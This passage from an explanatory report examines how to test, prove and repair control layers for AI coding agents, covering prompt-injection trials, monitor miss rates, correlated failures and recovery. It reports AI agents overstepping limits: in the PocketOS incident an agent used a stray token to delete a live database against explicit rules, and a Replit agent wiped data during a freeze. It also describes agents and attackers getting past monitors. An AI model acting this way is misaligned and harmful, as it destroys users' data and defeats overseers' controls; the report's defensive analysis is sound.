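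Project trust is a setting that limits what an agent accepts from an unfamiliar project. With the setting on, Gemini CLI had an attack success rate of 0%, but only because it did not start in any of the 40 trials. In the other four harnesses, the attack success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4% with no loss of utility.

### How many protections are on by default?

A protection that does well in a test can still be switched off in the product people use. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 coding harnesses. Two researchers and three AI models rated the evidence from documentation and, where available, source code.

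Of 400 cases, 205 were confirmed to have the mechanism and 83 to lack it, while the other 112 were unclear. Among the cases that had it, the mechanism was on by default in 96 and off until the user switched it on in 109.

The 109 settings that were off by default include 26 cases of auto-approval, which is safer off. Excluding those, 83 of 175 protections (47%) were off by default. Of these 83, 30 were read-only modes, which nobody would want on for ordinary programming. The headline figure therefore overstates the problem, but a buyer still can't assume that a documented protection is active.

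Closed-source products were much harder to assess. The researchers couldn't settle 53% of the combinations for these products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. They couldn't establish whether any of the 13 closed-source harnesses filtered prompt injections.

### The 72-scenario trial

Unlike these two designs, a trial in July 2026 compared layers sold by competing companies, those in Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned the trial from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

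Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something that would cause irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The results were:

| Agent and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
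| Anthropic's latest models, without permission checks (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with its classifier | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

These results are more informative about Claude than about auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to stop, and the attack success rate might have been close to zero even with a useless classifier. In Codex, by contrast, the classifier reduced successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to 42, so the trial is reasonable evidence that it stops many attacks that would otherwise succeed.

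Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the reported results. This makes the comparison fairer than using attacks designed for one of the tested models, but it may still be biased. Attacks designed for one Claude model might work better on its successors, or Anthropic might have trained those successors to resist similar attacks.

More importantly, nobody optimised these attacks against auto mode. Zero successes in 720 attempts can't rule out a low success rate even for the same kind of attack, and it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the classifier. Weeks later, Willison (2026) described an attack on auto mode discovered by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. The agent never followed the attacker's instructions, so this wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense and the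 trial would not have covered it.

Anthropic paid for the trial and had an interest in the result, though keeping the scenarios from its staff reduces one source of bias. Anthropic also disclosed several limitations. Trajectory Labs built the browser connection that both products used, and it left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its classifier by the time Anthropic published. Anthropic didn't report how much legitimate work the agents completed, so the trial doesn't show how much the protection interfered with that work.

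### Which design supports which claim?

The three tests differ most in how the attacker could respond, what the researchers compared, and whether they measured legitimate work:

| Test | Could attackers adapt to the layer? | Comparison | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Yes, with payment for success | Older versions of the system | Refusals on real traffic |
| HarnessSecurity-Bench | No | Each protection on and off | Checks on every task |
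| 72-scenario trial | No, only to an older model | Two products, with and without checks | None published |

Only the first design can support a claim about determined attackers, and that claim covers only attackers whose skills, rewards and feedback are similar to the testers'. The claim also can't be reduced to a percentage of attacks stopped, because testers who are free to experiment make many failed attempts before one succeeds.

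HarnessSecurity-Bench is better for deciding which settings to use, because it measures the benefits and drawbacks of each one. Its weakness is that it tests only one model, GLM-5.2, which followed many of the planted instructions and so gave the protections many attacks to stop. The Claude results in the 72-scenario trial suggest that a model that rarely follows such instructions would benefit less from the protections.

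A strong model can make a weak control layer look reliable in tests. Developers can test the layer separately by giving it harmful actions directly, so that it has to catch them without the model's help. Apollo did this by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Such a test can't show how the agent would react to being blocked, so developers also need to test the complete system.

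For the email assistant, the company could start by running known attacks and the 200 ordinary invoices with each protection on and off. This would cheaply identify protections that do nothing or block too much. The company could then pay outside testers to attack the remaining combination of protections, and withhold some of their successful attacks from the developers to check whether later fixes also stop attacks the developers haven't seen.

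Testers should attack the complete product that customers will use. While developing Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic found that ordinary software bugs could let harmful requests through even when the classifiers worked. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed those bugs. The product's developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the model, the harness or the rules, since each change can make new attacks possible.

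## How much evidence does a reliability claim need?

A test covers only a sample of the actions a layer will encounter, so a measured miss rate is an estimate. Its accuracy depends on how many independent cases the test contained and how closely they resemble the cases the layer will encounter in use.

### Nine misses in 52

Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, or about nine. If the true miss rate were 9%, you would expect about five misses, and nine would be unusually many. If it were 30%, you would expect about 16, and nine would be unusually few. Rates in between fit the result reasonably well. The range from 9% to 30% is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if someone repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. This one is a Wilson interval, which Kekatos and colleagues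 also use.

The false-block rate is known much more precisely. It was 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Dangerous calls are harder to collect than harmless ones. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, so estimating the miss rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 600 dangerous calls.

An interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for bias in how Anthropic collected the cases. Running the same 52 cases again wouldn't narrow it much, because repeated runs average out the classifier's inconsistency but add no new cases. Anthropic may have run them more than once, since the 6.6% it reports for the fast filter isn't a whole number of cases out of 52.

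### No successes in 720

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. Suppose each attack has a chance p of succeeding. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

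In the trial that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks on each Claude model succeeded in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%, on the success rate. But the trial had only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the other nine runs add nothing, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two. Testers can normally estimate how much the repeats add from how often results differ between runs of the same scenario, but with no successes there is no variation to measure.

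The same problem affects tests that count an agent's individual steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step depends on earlier ones, so standard formulas for independent trials don't apply. A thousand tool calls from ten long sessions may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, so it is safer to count sessions or scenarios.

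### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a layer has auto mode's March error rates, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. In 100,000 actions, it would produce roughly these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless (99,990) | 400 | 99,590 |

About 98% of the blocks are mistakes. Catching every dangerous action would barely change this, because the layer would still make 400 wrong blocks and only 10 correct ones. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, about a fiftieth of its current level. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Tether* about their own control layer for coding agents. Anyone who reviews blocks from a layer with these error rates will see about 50 false alarms for each real one, and may well stop reading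 them carefully.

Because dangerous actions are rare, the miss rate is also hard to measure on real work. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, testers would have to search about six million actions to collect 600 dangerous ones. They therefore usually insert synthetic attacks, but the miss rate they measure then applies to those attacks. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks as the miss rate on real traffic.

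Even with a fairly low miss rate, the risk adds up over repeated attempts. If the miss rate is 7%, the chance that at least one of ten independent dangerous attempts gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. To keep that chance below 5%, the miss rate for each attempt must be about 0.5%. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 600 independent test attacks without a miss.

### What a second layer adds

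Adding layers seems to be an easier way to achieve low failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the basic argument: if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of harm is one in 10 billion. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time, or 100 times in 10,000. Now suppose that neither layer can interpret commands hidden inside a script, and that 500 of the 10,000 dangerous actions use such commands. Both layers miss all 500, and each also misses 500 of the other 9,500, which brings its total to 10%. If those other misses are independent, the two layers have about 26 of them in common. Together they miss about 526 actions, or 5.3%, more than five times the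 1% expected if all their misses were independent. Adding a third layer with the same miss rate and the same weakness would only reduce this to 5.0%.

Real AI monitors produced similar numbers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four AI judges and a layer of 174 text-matching rules on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time (29 actions). Adding a third judge from the same company reduced the shared misses only to 26, while independence would predict about one. Using judges from different companies helped little.

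Some of this overlap arises because certain actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the extra shared misses, depending on how difficulty is measured, and could not determine what causes the rest. Whatever the cause, a second judge adds little if it struggles with the actions the first one misses.

Pairing a judge with the written rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and together with one of the judges they missed 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. With only seven shared misses, the true figure could be as high as 2.6%, so this result doesn't establish independence. The rules were much weaker outside the areas they were written for. On a set of mostly cloud-computing actions, they missed 53%, so the combination would let through about half of whatever the judge missed.

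A better score for one layer may not improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Developers should therefore test the combination, including any human review, and count the actions that get past every layer. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers missed 86.4% and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about 100 misses, and they shared 110. The failures were close to independent, so the human check added little mainly because the testers missed so much.

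Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so only the judge could catch it.

Programs written by different teams have a similar problem. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also often failed together. It also describes a study in which having five AI-written programs vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent. Both studies found that diversity helps, but that the failures were far from independent.

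### The limits of testing

For some systems, even a very low failure rate is too high. The target in aviation rules is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

Two papers from 1993 explain why this is a fundamental problem. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argues that combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem. Calculating the reliability of the combined system requires the rate at which the versions fail together, and measuring a rate that low takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

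In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a test. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a feasible test must have been very confident before it.

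Most control layers for software agents don't need anything this extreme, and testers can run thousands of simulated attacks in parallel. Supporting a claim of one miss in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 independent tests without a miss, which is realistic. A claim of one in a million takes about three million, and it would be hard to write that many substantially different attacks. In aviation, showing that a system meets LeClair and colleagues' proposed limit of one dangerous wrong activation in 100,000 flight hours would take about 300,000 flight hours without one.

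Later researchers looked for ways to combine tests with other evidence, such as a proof or a careful development process. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed a conservative Bayesian method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and update it as results arrive. They normally require a complete description of that starting belief, which few people can justify. The conservative version requires only one or two statements about it, then assumes the least favourable belief that fits them.

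For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from reviewing the code, that a layer misses at most one attack in 10,000. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it misses at most one in 1,000. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After n tests without a miss, the confidence is:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

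This reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. It needs fewer tests only because it starts from 90%, so the assessor has to defend that number. If it came from optimism, the final 95% would mean little. The tests still have to be independent and typical of real attacks.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying the probabilities for two layers is easier to justify. Suppose testing shows that a complicated layer misses one attack in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that a second, simpler layer contains any fault. The chance that an attack gets past both is then at most one in 100,000. The two numbers can be multiplied because whether the simple layer has a fault is settled before an attack arrives and doesn't depend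 on which attack it is. The assessor still has to justify the 1%, and doubts about the two numbers may be linked, for instance if both depend on the same understanding of the threat. Even so, this is a good reason to keep one layer simple enough to prove correct.

### Proving the layer's code

A proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. Recent policy engines for agents use Lean, a programming language whose proof checker verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

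Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved that their engine makes the right decision for every policy in its language and every history. They used temporal logic to define what each policy means, separately from the program that enforces it. They then proved that the program allows an action only if the action satisfies the policy under that definition and the program had all the data it needed, so it blocks the action if data is missing. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so agents don't have to wait for a proof at each tool call.

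This kind of proof rules out bugs in the engine, but a correct engine can still enforce a bad policy. So Sistla and colleagues also proved properties of the policy itself. Their layer, Tether, runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls. It translates the calls into 11 types of action, such as reading, copying or uploading, and checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the command's changes permanent.

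Their policy has 24 rules, and a reader can't easily tell whether they leave a gap. The researchers proved seven general statements about it, including that data labelled secret never reaches the agent in any run that starts without it. The proof is by induction. The statement holds at the start, and no action the policy allows can make it false, so it holds after any number of actions. A language model wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean, a proof checker, rejects any proof with an invalid step. When a statement is false, the model can look for a sequence of actions that violates it.

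### What the proofs leave out

The person who writes the policy can still specify the wrong thing. Sankar and colleagues used an AI model to help translate written customer service policies into Lean, then corrected the result by hand. Their proofs can't detect whether the translation left out a requirement. In tests with five models, agents without the layer made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it made none, as expected from the proof. An AI judge that used the original written policies still found apparent violations in 6.5% of conversations with the layer, compared with 9.7% without it. Some were the judge's mistakes, but others were violations of requirements missing from the Lean policy.

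A layer also needs correct information about what is happening. Some of those apparent violations involved incorrect records of a customer's consent. An AI model had produced these records from the conversation, and the proof assumes they are correct.

Tether's proofs likewise begin after it has translated system calls into actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that translation with randomly generated commands and with an AI agent told to get past the layer. They found gaps, including one that involved files with more than one name. As they fixed these over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%, while the proofs about the policy could have stayed true throughout. Each gap had a specific cause they could permanently remove, which is harder with an AI judge. But the final test had only ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each, so the true success rate could still be as high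 as about 2% if every round is independent, or about 26% if only the tasks are independent.

VeriMon, the formally verified version of the monitor MonPoly, also depends on its inputs. When Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple rule about where a payee's details came from, one planted line of text made the rule miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. VeriMon would apply that rule correctly to the false history and reach the same wrong answer.

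Finally, the proofs hold only if every relevant action passes through the layer. Tether can't track some methods of moving data between programs, so it blocks them. It also can't detect harm that lies in the meaning of text, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent may edit. Tether blocked 344 of 344 attacks, but that count excludes both kinds of case. The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so the result may overstate how well Tether would block new attacks.

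A buyer should also check which code a proof covers. Some of the proofs in *Agenra* (2026), another system with proofs in Lean, cover the functions that actually run, while others cover separate models of those functions. It states that its proofs rely on unverified assumptions about tool descriptions, the compiler and hidden side effects, among other things.

### When test results expire

A confidence interval applies only to new cases of the same kind as those in the test, and an attacker can look for a different kind. The limit of 0.4% or 4% from the Trajectory Labs trial covers attacks similar to its 72 scenarios, but not the attack on auto mode that Willison described weeks later. A conformal certificate can also become invalid when new cases differ in kind from those used to produce it.

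Error rates can also change when the agents do different work. Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source version of auto mode on two benchmarks with the same underlying model. On one, it missed 13% of attacks and wrongly blocked 35% of harmless runs. On the other, it missed 2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 6% of harmless runs.

Replacing the model behind a judge can have an even larger effect. Yang collected verdicts from Anthropic's Sonnet models three times on the same actions:

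| Collection | Model | Missed (of 560) | False alarms (of 379) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Sonnet 4.6, according to the operator's notes | 38 | 6 |
| Main | Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Repeat | Sonnet 4.6, confirmed for each call | 21 | 76 |

The newer model missed far more than the older one but raised very few false alarms. The first and third rows should describe the same model, but their results also differ greatly. Yang had changed the instructions and sent the actions in smaller batches, so a judge's prompt may matter as much as its version.

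An operator may not notice that a model has changed. In another part of the study, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with a version of Opus other than the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered. A company that relies on an AI judge should request a fixed version where it can, and check that field on every call.

The easiest useful test after a change is to give the old and new versions the same actions and look only at the cases where they disagree. In Yang's main collection, the judge missed 72 actions it had caught in the earlier collection and caught 15 it had missed. If the two setups were equally good, these 87 disagreements should split about evenly, so a 72 to 15 split is very unlikely to be chance. This comparison can show that a layer has become worse at stopping known attacks, but finding new weaknesses requires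 new attacks.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that developers must estimate failure rates again from new runs when the underlying model changes. The same should apply when the judge's instructions change or a new attack works on a similar product. Earlier results shouldn't count towards n in the rule of three. A proof about the policy engine holds whatever the agent proposes, so it stays valid when the agent's model is replaced. However, a new tool may give the agent a way to act that the layer doesn't check.

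## How does a system recover after a failure or an attack?

When a control layer blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to do its job. If the layer misses a harmful action, someone has to undo the damage. The miss may also reveal a flaw in the layer, which its developer has to fix without weakening something else.

### After a block

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the session continues, a rule Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. The agent receives a refusal instead of the tool's result, along with an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. For example, an agent blocked from deleting a folder might leave it alone, finish the rest of the task and mention the folder in its report. The agent can then usually recover from a mistaken block with one retry. If every block ended the session, a false-block rate of 0.4% would end about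 55% of sessions with 200 harmless calls (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Three independent false blocks in a row would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of occurring, so a run of three almost certainly has a common cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or the classifier may lack some fact about the company's systems, which Anthropic considers the usual explanation. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident, since 5,000 harmless calls would produce about 20 false blocks.

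Often nobody is there to ask, such as when an agent runs overnight. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Under the current rule, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few false blocks therefore no longer end a long job, but there is also no limit on how often an agent can try. Suppose an agent keeps proposing overreaching actions, and the classifier misses each one independently 17% of the time. If the run ends after three blocks in a row, the chance that at least one action gets through is 43%. With ten attempts, the chance is 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, and most agents probably stop sooner, but an operator who leaves agents unattended may want to add a limit.

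If Anthropic's server checks an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. It can also stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

### Getting out of an unsafe state

Most gates assume that the system starts out safe. Suppose two power lines are overloaded and an operator needs two actions to relieve them. After the first action, one line is still overloaded. A gate that allows only actions that lead to a safe state will block every possible first action, so both lines stay overloaded.

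*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that also allows actions that move the system towards safety. The gate tries each proposed action on a copy of a power-grid simulator. The action passes if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload more than about 5% worse. Otherwise, the language model that controls the grid can propose another action, up to three times per step.

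A simpler gate that allows any action that lowers the total overload can let one line get much worse. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so the gate allows the action even though one line's overload nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score avoids this problem. In some pairs of states, each state is better than the other in one respect. Any score ranks one above the other or gives them equal values, so a gate that relies on the score will allow a move that makes something worse.

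They tested the gates with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The table gives the number of runs in which the model cleared every overload:

| What the gate allows | Three selected scenarios (21 runs) | All 24 scenarios (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Only fully safe results | 0 | 0 |
| A total that stays about the same or falls (best setting) | 9 | 96 |
| No newly overloaded lines | 20 | 113 |
| SiLR's full rule | 21 | 120 |

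The zeros follow from the choice of scenarios, since all 24 require several actions. The three selected scenarios also make the gate based on totals look worse than it was overall. More surprisingly, the model recovered in only 1 of the 21 runs without any gate. The gate helped the model find a solution by rejecting bad proposals and prompting the model for others.

SiLR's rule has limits. Because the 5% allowance applies at every step, an overload could grow by about 48% over eight steps. The rule also forbids temporarily making one problem worse to fix another, which may sometimes be the only way to recover. But Zhou and colleagues checked 689 solvable scenarios that combined voltage problems with overloaded lines, and found an acceptable sequence of actions for each. The guarantee also requires a simulator that predicts the result of each action exactly. The tests met this requirement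 because the grid was itself a simulation. An email assistant has no such simulator, since nobody can simulate exactly how a recipient will respond.

### Undoing a harmful action

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning the system to it. Rollback loses every change made since the checkpoint, including legitimate work, so a company that saves a copy every night can lose up to a day of work.

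Rollback also can't change anything outside the system. Suppose the email assistant has a daily cap of $1,000 per recipient and pays a supplier $800 at 12:30. At 1:00, the operator restores everything to its state at noon. The supplier still has the money, but the rollback has erased the gate's record of the payment, so the assistant can now pay the supplier another $1,000. To prevent this, the operator has to exclude the gate's records from the rollback or rebuild them from the bank's records. If a malicious email caused the trouble, it may still be in the inbox, where the assistant will read it again.

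When an action has effects outside the system, the usual substitute for undoing it is a compensating action, which offsets those effects. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise such actions, which they called a saga. The designer divides a long task into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

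Suppose the assistant has to arrange a delivery by reserving a slot, paying a $300 deposit and emailing the customer's address to the driver. The driver isn't on the approved list, so the gate blocks the email. The block is correct, but it leaves the task half finished. Under the saga pattern, the system requests a refund of the deposit and then releases the slot. The supplier may keep a fee, so these compensating steps don't always restore the original position.

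How far an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool:

| Action | Type | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft or adding a contact | Reversible | Restore the earlier version |
| Scheduling a payment for tomorrow | Reversible until it is sent | Cancel it |
| Paying a regular supplier too much | Compensable | Request a refund |
| Paying a fraudster | Often irreversible | Ask the bank to try to recall the money |
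| Emailing personal data to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the people affected |

A designer can reduce the damage by putting irreversible steps last, when less can still go wrong, or by adding a delay before they take effect. For example, if the system holds each outgoing email for ten minutes, the email can still be cancelled during that time, but this helps only if a person or an automated check reviews it before it is sent.

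The gate also has to allow recovery actions. Once the user revokes the assistant's access, the policy forbids the assistant to send anything, including a refund request. The operator has to decide in advance whether to exempt certain recovery actions from the policy or assign them to a person or a separate program.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Most of what follows comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and the company's cloud provider, Railway.

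The agent was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, but the volume held the live database. According to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), there was no request for confirmation.

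PocketOS's backups were in the same volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane said he hadn't known this. Information Age reports that the newest usable backup was three months old. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and some rental companies couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

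On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable". If so, much of the harm came from the time it took to find and restore data that still existed. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026) that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the case.

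When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible apology whatever the cause. The request the agent sent to Railway is much better evidence of what it did.

### Which controls would have helped?

Written instructions didn't help. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings, and the agent broke them.

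The token the agent found gave access to everything in the account. A narrower one would have prevented the deletion. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process made the broad kind the easiest to create.

Crane complained that Railway's programming interface didn't require typing "DELETE" before a deletion, but an agent could have typed that too. A confirmation step would have been an effective control only if it had required a person to approve the deletion through a channel the agent couldn't use.

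A gate on the agent's commands might have prevented the deletion of the live database. Anthropic's instructions for auto mode cover a similar case from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. But auto mode's classifier misses some overreaching actions, and here it would have had to recognise that an ordinary-looking web request would delete the database.

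Delayed deletion is the most convincing remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the agent's action correctly beforehand. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, but API requests took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. In Abdelwahab's simplified version of the code, the system calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. The customer can cancel the deletion until that time. The delay only helps if someone notices the scheduled deletion within 48 hours and the agent can't shorten the wait.

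Railway already knew about the gap before PocketOS lost its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS loss. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

The fix also doesn't cover every way to lose data. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes another customer who erased data inside a database without deleting the volume. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS and was told that these were "two very different scenarios". A company needs backups that survive both kinds of mistake, stored where the agent can't reach them.

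Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Chandler reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after the founder, Alexey Grigorev, paid for faster support. Grigorev then added safeguards outside the agent: backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion.

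### Repairing the layer

When someone finds a flaw in the control layer, the operator has to limit the damage while the developer works on a fix. Anthropic can switch off auto mode from its servers, so that new sessions start with manual approval. People can keep working, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so manual approval may protect less than auto mode, even when auto mode has a known flaw. A company can also block the specific action with a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

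The fix needs testing against attacks the developer hasn't seen, as in Apollo Research's two-week pilot with auto mode. Apollo's attacks covered general failures, data leaks and threats to safety, and it shared attacks and recommendations with Anthropic.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information. For example, the classifier's input now includes whether a code repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that many errors by such classifiers come from missing information.

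Anthropic reported that the repair cut the overall miss rate from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, however, the repaired system caught only about half of those it had previously missed and began missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The 2% applies to the attacks the old classifier caught, a much larger group than those it missed. With a 12% miss rate, the old classifier would miss 120 of 1,000 attacks and catch 880. The repair would fix about 60 of the misses and create about 18 new ones, leaving 78. If the old classifier had missed fewer than about 4% of attacks, a repair with the same rates would have created more misses than it fixed. Because a fix can create new misses, developers should rerun old attacks as well as try new ones after every fix. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions.

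Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. The choice directly affects recovery because blocking early leaves less to undo. However, early blocking also stops some changes that would never have caused harm, while waiting gives the monitor fewer chances to catch the problem. Apollo plans to repeat this red-teaming when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the risks from AI models increase.

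### Measuring recovery

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know. Here they are with the PocketOS deletion as an example:

| Measure | Definition | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the harmful action until someone or something notices | Unclear |
| Time to contain | From detection until no further harm can follow | Too late to matter, since the deletion took nine seconds |
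| Time to restore | From the harmful action until the system works with its data back | About three days |
| Share of state restored | How much of the lost data or function comes back | At first only data at least three months old, later apparently everything |
| Repeat failures | How often the same weakness causes harm again | At least one earlier customer had lost a volume in the same way |

When harm builds up over time, how long it takes to notice the problem and how long it takes to stop it matter most. If an assistant sends ten bad emails a minute, and the operator takes six minutes to notice and another four to stop it, the assistant will have sent 100. Only prevention or restoration can help when the harm happens all at once.

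An average recovery rate can leave out undetected failures, so reports should state which failures it counts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a control framework for robots that recovered in 90.7% of cases over 1,000 simulated trials. With the framework, robots continued unsafely after conditions changed in 22.2% of cases, down from 100%. But the framework missed 38.7% of violations. If the recovery rate covers only the violations it detected, the robots recovered from about 56% of all violations.

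SiLR's power-grid tests measure whether a system returns to safety within a fixed number of steps. When Zhou and colleagues tried the same rule on managing batteries in buildings, each of four models recovered in 10 to 15 of its 15 runs. Recovery also depends on the agent finding the right actions, even when the gate would allow them. In one scenario, the gate allowed everything that Gemma 3, one of the models, proposed, but the model never found the last step.

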